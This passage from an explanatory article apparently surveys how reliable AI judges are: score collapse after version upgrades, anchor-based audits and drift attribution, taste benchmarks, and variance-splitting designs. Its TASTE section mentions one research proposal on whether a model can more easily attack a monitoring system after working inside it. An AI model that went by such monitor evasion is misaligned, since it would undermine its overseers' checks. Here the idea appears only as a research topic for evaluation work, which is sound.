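Mistral-Small 3.2 still appeared to read the proposals. Its explanations differed from one proposal to the next. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for clean ones (8.75 against 8.0 on average), whereas Mistral-Small 3.1 had listed fewer. So the new model could find flaws, but they hardly affected its scores.

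Changing the temperature had no effect on the collapse, but rewording the rubric reduced it. With the reworded rubric at the original temperature, the share of anchors that received the most common score fell from 90% to 65%, and separation rose from 0.24 to 0.92. The new model's scores were still less spread out than the old model's, and the same rewording hardly affected the old model.

The researchers then gave the same models 48 short pieces of Python code, half of them with a planted bug. Mistral-Small 3.2 was again more lenient than 3.1, by 0.79 standard deviations, but only 31% of its scores were identical. Separation barely changed, from 1.66 to 1.50. The collapse therefore depends on the combination of model, wording and task. A planted bug gives a judge a definite reason to mark the work down, whereas a proposal's weaknesses are often a matter of degree. But the code test changed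 both the rubric and the material, so it can't show which change prevented the collapse.

The other families' shifts didn't carry over to code either. Qwen's leniency nearly disappeared, with a shift of 0.08. A team that uses one judge for both proposals and code needs to test a new version on both. Rewording the prompt may fix a collapsed judge, but the team would then need to test the new wording on fresh items.

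### Which upgrades made judges more accurate

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked whether upgrades make judges agree more closely with human labels. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. Three of their datasets contain pairwise comparisons: LLMBar (which tests whether judges can recognise an answer that follows instructions), PandaLM and a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena. They compared each model with the next larger size or later release on all three datasets, which gave 18 tests.

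Only two comparisons showed a significant improvement after correcting for the number of tests. Both were between the 1.7 and 4 billion parameter versions of Qwen3, where the larger model raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also did better on Chatbot Arena. None of the MiniMax upgrades changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. A larger model wasn't always better, since Qwen3 scored 77.9% on PandaLM at the smallest size and 76.9% at the largest.

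The other upgrades may still have changed individual verdicts. If a new judge corrects 60 of the old judge's mistakes and makes 60 new ones, its accuracy stays the same even though 120 verdicts have changed. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) calls the new mistakes regressions and recommends checking for them item by item. The paper, which studied judges of search results, also warns that a prompt validated for one version may not suit the next version in the same family.

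Some teams train their own judges and retrain them as the models being judged improve. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested whether judges trained on strong models' answers could still assess answers from weaker, older models. Accuracy on the older answers fell slightly when the judges were trained to imitate example judgements, but could improve when they were trained to prefer better judgements over worse ones.

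### Auditing a new version with anchors

Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 judgements on an anchor set before a new judge scores anything important.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell items apart? | More than half the scores have the same value, or separation is below 0.30 | Withhold it |
| Has the order changed? | The old and new rankings agree less than either judge agrees with itself | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
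| Has the origin moved? | More than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions differ | Calibrate |

The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing results from the open-weight models, then tried them on two commercial pairs. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors. Separation stayed high, and 12.5% of decisions changed, so the audit recommended calibration. On 220 other proposals, the two models differed in 33% of decisions, and calibrating on the anchors reduced this to 19%. In the second pair, DeepSeek's Pro model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its cheaper Flash model, and the audit again recommended calibration.

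But the rule they applied to these pairs left out the question about order. GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.5's rankings of the anchors correlated at 0.85, while repeated runs of each model correlated at 0.89 and 0.92. Under the full audit, the result would therefore have been to rescore or keep the old judge. The same is true for Qwen and Gemma, so the full audit would have ruled out calibration for every pair whose repeat noise the researchers measured. A small drop in correlation shouldn't be enough to rule out calibration. The audit needs a minimum drop that counts as a warning, which would depend on whether the team cares about the exact ranking or only about a pass mark.

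The audit is best at detecting a collapse. The share of identical scores is a more reliable sign of collapse than separation, which was so unstable for Mistral that resampling the anchors raised the warning only 51% of the time. For judges that hadn't collapsed, about 24 anchors usually led to the same recommendation as all 48, but this works only if the set deliberately includes both clean and flawed items. With eight anchors drawn at random, separation couldn't be calculated in 62% of trials because one group was missing. A few anchors can also change a verdict that is close to a threshold. The 12.5% for the GPT models represents 6 of the 48 anchors, and with two fewer the audit would not have recommended calibration.

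Constructed anchors can overstate a shift because they contain more extreme items than ordinary work does. If a new judge scores flawed proposals 2 points lower and sound ones the same, the average falls by 1 point on a set of anchors that is half flawed. If only a fifth of real proposals are flawed, their average falls by 0.4 points. This may be why Gemma's shift was 0.30 on the anchors and 0.11 on the pool, since Gemma 3 had scored the flawed anchors too generously. Anchors can also understate a shift, as they did for GPT, where it was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. A team can reduce the error by measuring the shift separately for weak, middling and strong items, then weighting each group's shift by its share of the real work.

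The range of the anchors' scores matters too. Gemma 3 gave its anchors only scores from 6 to 8, and Zhang and Yang fitted this conversion to 24 of them:

new score = 2.5 × old score − 11.67

The conversion turns an 8 into 8.3 and a 6 into 3.3, but a 4 into −1.7. Applying it to the other proposals made the average gap between the versions much larger than it was without calibration.

If the team only wants to keep the old judge's scale, it can use that judge's scores for the anchors instead of human scores, provided it collects and stores them while the judge is still available. Calibrating to human scores can also bring the new judge's scores closer to people's. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to calibrate each version separately, which shrank the apparent drop between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 from 133 points to 0.1 on average. The judges still disagreed with people about individual essays.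 Overall, adjusting the average with 100 essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160.

Detecting that a new version scores higher or lower on average takes fewer items. By re-scoring 20 essays with both versions, Sunkavalli could detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a drop of 19 points for Claude Opus, took about 100 essays. If the differences between the two versions' scores have a standard deviation of 47 points, the lowest Sunkavalli found, the standard error of the average difference is 10.5 points for 20 essays and 4.7 for 100.

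### Did the judge change, or the product?

Many companies use an AI judge to monitor a product continuously, for example by scoring a chatbot's answers every day. If the scores fall, the chatbot may have got worse, or an unannounced update may have made the judge harsher. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes using anchors, which are fixed examples that people have already scored. Because the anchors never change, only a change in the judge can shift the scores it gives them.

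1. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores every anchor, and the team records the average gap between its scores and the human ones.
2. During monitoring, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor after every few live answers.
3. One statistical test looks for falling scores on the live answers, and a second looks for a changed gap on the anchors.
4. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of answers after the product test does, the verdict is that the judge changed. If only the product test raises an alarm in that time, the verdict is that the product changed.

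The waiting period in the last step is called the guard window. It gives the anchor test time to detect a change in the judge, because a harsher judge also lowers the live scores and may set off the product alarm first.

The anchor test works like a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. After each anchor, it multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ × (usual gap − new gap)

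where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the new score is known. Li rescales the gap to run from 0 to 1, so that 0.5 means the judge and people agree. Suppose the usual gap is 0.5, the judge becomes harsher and the gap drops to 0.4. With λ = 1, the wealth grows by 10% per anchor and passes 100 after 49 anchors. Real scores are noisier, so it would usually take longer. A second series bets that the judge has become more lenient.

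If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the wealth ever reaching 100 to 1 in 100. With five criteria and two directions there are ten series of bets, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%. This holds however often the team looks at the results and whenever it decides to stop. With an ordinary significance test, each new look adds another chance of a false alarm. When Li repeated a standard test at the 5% level after every new anchor score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed.

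Li built these streams from existing answers with human ratings. Each stream contained 1,200 answers, and the change came after the first 300. In one experiment, Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, made the answers worse, or did both. The judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth answer. Each row of the table covers 60 streams.

| What changed | Verdict: judge | Verdict: product | No alarm |
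|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 58 |
| Product | 2 | 41 | 17 |
| Judge | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 60 | 0 | 0 |

When Li used only 50 anchors and re-scored one after every twentieth answer, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 streams in which only the judge had changed. This happened because the product alarm went off long before the anchor alarm did.

Li also tried two real changes of judge. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The method detected this in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries, but in the chatbot streams detection typically took about 500 answers. This wasn't a hard test of attribution, because the product test detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge can't trigger it. Li calls the replacement a silent version bump, but it also moves to a different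 class of model, so it may not resemble the updates that providers make unannounced.

Giving the same judge a stricter prompt was a harder test. With a guard window of 50 answers, the method wrongly attributed the change in scores to the product in 29 of 120 streams of chatbot answers. Widening the window to 300 reduced this to 10, but also meant waiting longer before attributing a change to the product. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores more, the errors fell from 5 to none.

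Li's proof covers the error of attributing a change to the judge when only the product has changed. It does not cover the opposite error, attributing a judge change to the product, although Li concludes that the method guarantees this almost never happens. The experiment with 50 anchors shows that this second error can be very common, and the team has to control it with enough anchors and a wide enough guard window.

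The 10% limit also assumes that the team knows the judge's usual gap exactly. Li treats it as exact because the method stores the judge's original scores. But if the judge's scores vary between runs, its true average gap may differ slightly from the stored one. Over a long enough period, even a small difference could set off an alarm. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would make the estimate more accurate, and ignoring very small changes would make the test more robust.

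The human scores must still represent the standard that the company wants, and people's standards can drift too. The method also detects a change in the judge only if it affects the anchors' scores. If an update affects only how the judge scores code, an anchor set with little code may miss it. The method returns the verdict "judge" even when both the judge and the product have changed, so this verdict doesn't rule out a change in the product. The company then has to recalibrate or replace the judge and check the product again.

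Li's test also uses only averages. In the example with five proposals, giving more weight to soundness changed the ranking but left the average at 6.2, so the test wouldn't detect the change. Zhang and Yang's audit could, because it compares rankings, but someone has to know when to run it. A company that relies on a hosted judge could monitor it continuously with Li's test and run the full audit both on a schedule and whenever the provider announces a new version.

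## What tests of taste show about consistency

Checking a judge against anchors requires human scores that people accept as the standard. Such scores are hard to get for research ideas, stories and music videos, because nobody can check a verdict against a correct answer. Researchers who test AI judges on this kind of work often call the ability to judge it "taste".

A test of taste can measure how often a judge agrees with experts, how often different models agree with each other, or how often one judge agrees with itself. Many report agreement with experts and call it accuracy. Unless accuracy is very high, it gives little information about how often a judge agrees with itself.

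### What accuracy implies about repeat agreement

Suppose a judge goes through a set of pairs twice, picking the better candidate in each, and matches the experts on a share a of the pairs both times. On any pair where the two runs differ, one of them must have missed the experts' choice. Each run misses 1 − a of the pairs, so the runs differ on at most 2(1 − a) of them:

repeat agreement ≥ 1 − 2(1 − a) = 2a − 1

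Agreement falls this low only if the two runs never miss the same pair.

| Accuracy in each run | Lowest possible repeat agreement | Repeat agreement if misses are random |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 20% | 52% |
| 77% | 54% | 65% |
| 95% | 90% | 90.5% |

The upper limit is always 100%, so perfect repeat agreement doesn't imply any particular accuracy.

Two judges with 60% accuracy can therefore have very different problems. One might match the experts on the same 60% of pairs every time. Its repeat agreement is 100%, so asking it again doesn't help. Its errors come from a stable preference that the experts don't share. The other might have a 60% chance of matching the experts on each pair. Its repeat agreement is only 52%, but taking the majority of eleven votes would raise its accuracy to 75%.

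By the same inequality, if two runs agree on a share s of the pairs, their average accuracy can't exceed (1 + s)/2. A judge that repeats only 70% of its choices can't average more than 85% accuracy, whatever standard is used, so a repeat test can rule out high accuracy without expert labels.

### How TASTE got researchers to agree

Anthropic's benchmark of AI safety proposals shows how much work it takes to establish a standard for judging them. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. One proposal would test whether a model can attack a monitoring system more easily after working inside it. The researchers recruited ten people with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each set of three proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence. They then discussed their disagreements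 in pairs and revised their scores.

The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of someone from the other discussion pair. Chance is about 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues attribute the rise from 53% to 68% to discussion combined with filtering for strong confidence. Without the filter, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Among confident preferences, agreement rose by 9 points, but each stage had only about 70 comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance. Averaging each researcher's scores with their partner's gave 57%, so if the gain is real, it came from the conversation and not from pooling opinions. Perhaps talking helped people recognise which of their opinions they could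 defend.

The recordings suggest why researchers disagreed so much. Claude Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one person had misread the proposal, a mistake that a second reading can fix. In 23%, the researchers expected different experimental results, and in 21% they gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. A researcher could make those judgements the same way every time and still disagree with a colleague.

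For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, and a single researcher supplied 38 of the labels.

Experienced researchers match these labels an estimated 77% of the time. Most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, which often had different reviewers. So for each proposal, the estimate uses a randomly chosen score from someone who hadn't discussed it with the labeller, then checks which proposal scored higher. Using only people who had scored both proposals gives 83%, but covers just 50 pairs. When the pairs over the limit on appearances are removed at random instead of by a fixed rule, the estimates range from 70% to 82%.

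All these figures measure agreement between people. Nobody scored the same proposals again after a break, so it is unknown how often the researchers would agree with their own earlier judgements. Even if one proposal in each pair really is better, 77% agreement means the labels and the other researchers' choices can average at most 88.5% accuracy.

### How models did on TASTE

Fable 5 had the highest accuracy of the 19 models, at 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest, at 41%. Each figure has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because proposals appear in more than one pair, so the pairs aren't independent.

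The gap between Fable 5 and people is fairly convincing on the full benchmark, but it isn't clear that Fable 5 is better than the other models, or even better than chance. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. The 19 scores have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, about the same as the 5.2 that guessing would produce. The evidence in favour of Fable 5 is that it scored 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions when it could see the questions, and that its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, but both results come from the same small set of pairs.

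The gap between people and Fable 5 also depends on which pairs are included. Four proposals appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs without them, people score about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, a difference well within the margin of error.

The framing of the request also mattered. The main test asked the model to predict a particular researcher's preference. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgement instead, Fable 5's score stayed at 60%, but Claude Opus 5's rose from 51% to 62%.

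They also had models score one proposal at a time, from 1 to 5 with two decimal places, and inferred which of each pair the model preferred. Fable 5 reached 58% accuracy this way, compared with 60% when it saw both proposals. The two methods may still have disagreed on many pairs. By the same reasoning as before, these accuracies guarantee only that the methods agreed on at least 58 + 60 − 100 = 18% of the pairs. Finding the actual rate would require comparing the verdicts pair by pair.

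### The repeat and order tests in TASTE

The appendix to *TASTE* contains a repeat test and a swap test. Both measure the average change in the model's stated probability when it answers again.

| Model | Same order, asked again | Order swapped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 points | 4 points | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 8 | 8 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 20 | 56% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 16 | 25 | 52% |
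| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 17 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 10 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 24 | 41% |

For Fable 5 and Kimi K3, swapping the order changed judgements no more than asking again did. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of these models on repeats, but its judgements changed three times as much when the order was swapped. Across all 19 models, those less sensitive to order tended to be more accurate (a correlation of −0.46). This is weak evidence of a link, because little of the spread in accuracy seems to reflect real differences between models.

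These shifts don't show how often a verdict changed, because a small move from 52% to 48% reverses the choice and a larger one from 95% to 75% doesn't. If most of Fable 5's probabilities are well away from 50%, it must agree with itself on repeats far more often than the 20% that its accuracy guarantees. Most of its disagreements with the researchers would then recur, so extra votes wouldn't remove them. The accuracy figures average over both orders and two versions of the prompt, so a single answer is probably less reliable than they suggest.

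One version of the prompt shows the model the research question and the other hides it. The rubric told reviewers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question. On the 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, five leading models averaged 29% accuracy with the question visible and 47% with it hidden. Fable 5 classified 42% of the models' explanations for these pairs as based mainly on fit with the question. Baig and colleagues treat this as a bias towards following instructions. Hiding the question seems to remove the bias, but 47% is still no better than guessing.

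Models may also have stable tastes that differ from the researchers'. Claude Opus 4.8's opinion of which proposal was more important correlated with its own preferences at 0.74 and with the researchers' labels at 0.09. Its opinion of which was more novel correlated with its own preferences at −0.04 and with the researchers' labels at 0.51. It could apparently recognise the novelty that researchers liked, but gave it almost no weight. Repeating the request wouldn't change this weighting, though different instructions might.

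### When a fixed habit passes for taste

TasteBench, a benchmark of visual design, branding, books and technical work, shows how a judge could pass a test of taste without assessing quality. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, collected 250 pairs in a pilot and had three experts choose the better item in each. The preferred item was in the first slot 95.6% of the time, so a program that always picked the first item would have achieved that score and given the same answers every time. Another program scored 91.2% by looking for a telltale word in the file names.

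The swap test reveals the first habit but not the second, because the file name moves with the item. A judge that relied on file names would pass both the repeat and swap tests, so the tester has to remove or scramble the names and see whether the verdicts change.

Wu and colleagues put the preferred work in each of the two slots equally often before testing models. All five models scored 100% on brands, books and technical work, and between 84% and 91% on visual design. Position can't explain the perfect scores, and file names can't fully explain them either, because the telltale word identified only 83% of the preferred books. The most likely reason is that the pairs were easy. The experts were unanimous on 247 of the 250 pairs, whereas the researchers in *TASTE* initially agreed barely more often than chance.

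Two models took both tests. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 96% on TasteBench and 48% on TASTE, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96% and 52%. Neither test is strong evidence of how consistent these models are on work of ordinary difficulty. Nearly any competent judge will give the same verdict twice on an obvious pair. Wu and colleagues recommend treating a category as unmeasured when every model gets full marks in it.

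### When models agree with each other

Some researchers avoid needing expert labels by asking whether models share the same taste. *Understanding Machine Taste* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 373 songs and 278 music videos by 14 K-pop girl groups. Six versions of audio models compared the songs, and 28 versions of vision models compared the videos without sound. The researchers combined each model's choices into a ranking for each group.

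They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. It ranged from 0.137 to 0.427 for songs and from 0.470 to 0.769 for videos. These ranges understate the contrast, because random rankings by m models give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.17 for six models but only 0.04 for 28. The average correlation between two models' rankings is easier to compare:

average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

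This runs from −0.04 to 0.31 for songs and from 0.45 to 0.76 for videos. An individual song's rank could vary widely. One audio model ranked "Hold On Tight" second of the 30 songs by the group aespa, and two other models from the same family ranked it last.

Wang and colleagues describe the result as a difference in aesthetic preferences. The audio models may instead have been inconsistent with themselves. As a rough rule, noise reduces the correlation between two rankings like this:

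observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between each model's ranking and a second ranking by the same model. If both are 0.3, two models with identical taste would show a correlation of only 0.3. Position bias could also lower the correlation between models. Each song appeared equally often in both slots, so a model that almost always picked the first would give every song nearly the same total, and its few other choices would decide its ranking.

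Each model judged every pair five times in each order, so the data could show how consistent its judgements were. Wang and colleagues used these ten verdicts per pair to build the rankings, but they don't report how often the verdicts matched.

High agreement between models doesn't prove good taste either. Of the 28 vision models, 24 belong to the Qwen or InternVL families, and models from one family probably judge in similar ways. Agreement across families was also substantial, but different developers' models can learn the same preferences from similar data. If the models all preferred expensive-looking sets, for example, they would agree closely whether or not the videos with those sets were better.

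### Identical top marks

A judge can also look consistent because it barely distinguishes between items. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared 100 short stories by people with 100 by five AI models. Llama 3.3 70B rated every story from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, using a separate request for each quality. It gave every AI-written story a 5 for effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality, value and overall creativity.

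Human readers gave the AI stories an average of 3.27 for creativity and the human stories 3.16, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The judge's averages were 5.00 and 4.90, respectively.

Tutone and colleagues repeated the ratings three times at a low temperature but don't report the repeat agreement. If every score in every run was a 5, raw agreement was 100% and the standard deviation was zero. Cohen's kappa would then be undefined, because observed and chance agreement would both be 1, making the formula 0/0. The intraclass correlation would also be undefined, because there would be no variation to divide between stories and repeats.

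These perfectly repeated scores give no information about the stories. Every AI story received the same score, so all 4,950 pairs are ties, and choosing the best story by score amounts to choosing at random. The judges that lost resolution after an upgrade had the same problem. A report that gives only repeat agreement would make all of these judges look excellent.

The scale probably contributed. Its instructions defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect". A competent short story can easily meet that standard, which left no room to reward a better one. Pairwise comparisons might have revealed differences between stories, as might averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each.

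Tutone and colleagues attribute the high marks to self-preference, but none of the five AI authors was a Llama model like the judge, so a general preference for AI-written prose is a better explanation. They also overstate their findings when they conclude that the judge's scores failed to correlate with human ones. On the human-written stories, the rank correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.31 for elaboration, both statistically significant, though it was only 0.01 for surprise. With about two readers per story, noise in the human ratings would have lowered these correlations even for a perfect judge. The study used one older judge, and stronger models may give more varied scores.

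### Experts, citations and other yardsticks

Whether a judge has good taste can depend on the standard used. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) chose citations as the standard, on the grounds that they record a research community's verdict over time. They paired papers from the same field and period and asked models to predict, from titles and abstracts, which paper had more citations. This gave them 720,341 pairs for training, far more than anyone could label by hand.

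Training raised one Qwen3 model's accuracy on the main test from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. Its accuracy on papers published in 2025, after the training period, rose from 71.7% to 83.1%, which shows that what it learned still applied to newer papers. But citations also reflect fashionable topics and well-known authors, so a model that learns which subjects attract citations may be a poor guide to which project a particular team should start.

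Tong and colleagues report accuracy "with position-swap consistency". They apparently count a pair as correct only if the model is right in both orders, since one small model scored 5.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing under ordinary scoring. Under the stricter rule, guessing at random in each order scores 25% on average, and always picking the first paper scores 0%. A score of 82.7% would mean that the model chose the same paper in both orders on at least 82.7% of pairs. The figure is therefore more informative about consistency than ordinary accuracy, but it is not directly comparable with Fable 5's 60%.

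Peer reviewers' scores are another measure of quality, but a narrower one when reviewers rate only soundness, as in the data Zhang and Yang used to compare judge versions. A proposal can have a sound method and still not be worth doing. Popularity is an even less direct measure. In the K-pop study, the vision models' combined rankings had correlations of 0.36 to 0.66 with early YouTube views for three groups, but only the highest was significant after correction. Viewers also heard the songs, which the models didn't.

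Citation counts can also change, much as people's standards did on Chatbot Arena. A paper with fewer citations than another after one year may have more after five, so a verdict that was correct at first would become wrong.

### Adding consistency to a taste test

A taste test can measure consistency by asking for each verdict twice and sorting the pairs of verdicts by whether the judge matched the experts both times, once or never. This can distinguish two judges with the same 60% accuracy. If one matches the experts twice on 60% of pairs and never on 40%, it has consistent preferences that partly differ from theirs. If the other matches them twice on 36%, once on 48% and never on 16%, its verdicts are mostly noisy. *TASTE* and the K-pop study already have repeated verdicts, so they would only need to report them this way.

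The repeat test does not need expert labels, so it can also cover far more pairs. The 135 proposals in *TASTE* can form 9,045 pairs, but only 92 passed the filters. Those 92 are also a poor sample for measuring consistency, because the filters kept pairs that at least one expert found clear. Funders often have to choose between much closer proposals, and a judge may be far less consistent on those.

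The experts should also judge some pairs twice, several weeks apart and without seeing their earlier answers. If they repeat only 80% of their own choices, a judge that matches them 77% of the time is doing about as well as anyone could expect, but if they repeat 98%, the same match rate would mean that the judge's taste differs from theirs.

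## How to design a consistency test and read its result

Asking an AI judge for every verdict twice shows how much its verdicts vary when nothing else changes. They may also depend on the wording of the instructions, the order of the candidates or the work the judge graded earlier in the session. A tester can study these causes one at a time, but a crossed design also shows how much each contributes to the total variation, by combining every item with every wording, order and session and repeating each combination.

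### A crossed design

Suppose a tester has 40 pairs of essays and wants to try five wordings of the instructions, both orders of each pair, three sessions and two repeats. Testing every combination takes 40 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 2,400 calls. If the judge scores essays one at a time, there is no order to swap, so 40 essays take 1,200 calls.

If every call opens a new, empty session, then another session is just another repeat. To separate the effect of the session from the variation between repeats, the tester can prepare three session histories, each containing a few different essays and their grades, and send every request twice after each history.

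*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports a crossed experiment with 40 items, 48 prompts, both orders, two temperatures and four repeats, for a total of more than 60,000 calls across two judges. The prompt had a detectable effect on both judges, and did again on 120 new items. In a smaller follow-up, one judge's verdicts varied more from call to call when it could reason before answering. A tester should therefore use the settings the judge will have in practice.

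### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, treats each score as a sum. With items, wordings and repeats, the sum is

score = overall average + item + wording + (item × wording) + residual

The item term is how highly the judge rates an essay in general. The wording term is how much a wording raises or lowers every score. The item-by-wording term is the additional effect a wording has on a particular essay's score, and the residual is what still varies when the tester repeats the identical request. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores.

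As an example, say that the variance is 0.60 for items, 0.15 for item-by-wording and 0.25 for the residual, and that no wording is harsher overall than another. Dependability is the share of the variance that comes from the items:

dependability = item variance / (item variance + error variance)

error variance = item-by-wording variance / wordings + residual variance / total calls

| Calls for each essay | Error variance | Dependability | Typical error in points |
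|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Five repeats of one wording | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| One call in each of five wordings | 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.28 |

Repeating one wording doesn't reduce the 0.15 variance from the interaction between wording and items, so even a thousand repeats couldn't raise dependability above 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. Six wordings with one call each would reach 0.90. Orders and sessions also interact with the items, and averaging over more of them reduces the variance they add.

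To estimate the variances, the tester calculates a mean square for each source, which is a scaled average of squared deviations. With w wordings and r repeats, the expected mean squares are

residual: residual variance

item-by-wording: residual variance + r × item-by-wording variance

item: residual variance + r × item-by-wording variance + w × r × item variance

With five wordings and two repeats, the example gives mean squares of 0.25 for the residual, 0.55 for the essay-by-wording interaction and 6.55 for essays. The interaction variance is therefore (0.55 − 0.25)/2 = 0.15, and the essay variance is (6.55 − 0.55)/10 = 0.60. Without repeats, there is no separate residual mean square, so the tester can't tell whether an essay's score changed because of the wording or by chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs for this reason.

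Splitting the variance in scores only into between-question and within-question parts can mislead. Yagubyan found that 55.3% of the variance in single scores lay between questions and 44.7% within them, and interpreted the first as real quality differences and the second as random noise. But the intraclass correlations for his two judges imply noise of only 42% and 23%, so the pooled 44.7% probably also includes disagreement between the judges. The 55.3% also includes any mistake that a judge repeats on every run, which is then misread as a difference in quality.

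### What the calculation assumes

The wordings must be a fair sample of those someone might reasonably have used. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires every wording to keep the same rubric, content, answer format, scoring mode and amount of reasoning. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) allows more variation, treating a basic prompt, a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitates document retrieval as samples from a single set of common strategies. The stricter rule seems better for a consistency test. If asking for reasoning changes the scores, the team can decide whether to ask for it, but it has no way to tell which of two equivalent wordings is right.

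The calculation also assumes that the effects are independent and that their variances are about the same for every item. The second assumption often fails because many judges give the same verdict every time on some items and are close to guessing on others.

Averaging reduces only the variation that the tester samples at random. Temperature and the judge model are choices, so *Hidden Measurement Error* recommends reporting how the result changes with them. In Sunkavalli's essay study, using a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge, but moved the average scores by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. A repeat-agreement figure therefore describes a judge at one temperature, while the judge's leniency may hardly depend on temperature.

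The right coefficient depends on whether the team needs to rank essays or to judge them against a fixed level, such as a pass mark. Statisticians use the generalizability coefficient for rankings and reserve the name dependability for levels. Suppose the wordings in the example also differ in overall harshness, with a variance of 0.10. This doesn't change the ranking if every essay gets the same wordings. For levels, harshness counts as error, and dependability falls to 0.67 with five repeats of one wording and to 0.86 with five wordings. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports both coefficients for the average score from seven providers' models.

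A leaderboard compares systems rather than single answers, so it needs a different calculation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* therefore treats the variance between systems as the signal. If a judge likes one chatbot's style, adding more questions won't remove that chatbot's advantage. With one judge and a system-by-judge variance of 0.02, this preference contributes 0.02 to the error variance whether there are 100 questions or 10,000. Using four judges reduces that contribution to 0.005.

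### An item response model for judges

Item response theory separates students' ability from the difficulty of exam questions. Choi, Park and colleagues apply it to AI judges in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They treat the texts that the judge scores as the students and different versions of the prompt as the exam questions.

They use the graded response model, which is meant for ordered grades such as 1 to 5. It gives the probability that a text of quality θ receives at least grade k under prompt version p:

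P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

The quality θ is the same under every version of the prompt. The discrimination α measures how sharply the judge separates good texts from bad ones under version p, and the threshold β is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of getting grade k or higher. Suppose α is 2 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5. A text with θ = 0.5 then has a 50% chance of getting at least a 4, and one with θ = 1.5 has an 88% chance. If a typo in the prompt raised the threshold to 1.0, the first text's chance would drop to 27%.

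The model estimates θ from the judge's own scores, so θ measures quality by the judge's standard, which may be only weakly related to human judgements of quality.

Choi and colleagues compared the original prompt with three altered versions that should not change the scores. One had typos in five words, one had three extra line breaks and one replaced five verbs or adjectives with synonyms. Seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored summaries, dialogues, chatbot answers and images at temperature 0.

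Two figures summarise the result. The first is the coefficient of variation, C_V. For each of the four versions of the prompt, the researchers calculate how much estimated quality varies among texts that received the same grade, and average this over the grades. C_V is the standard deviation of the four averages divided by their mean, and they accept values up to 0.10. The second figure is marginal reliability, the share of the variation in estimated quality that isn't uncertainty in the estimates. They accept values of at least 0.70.

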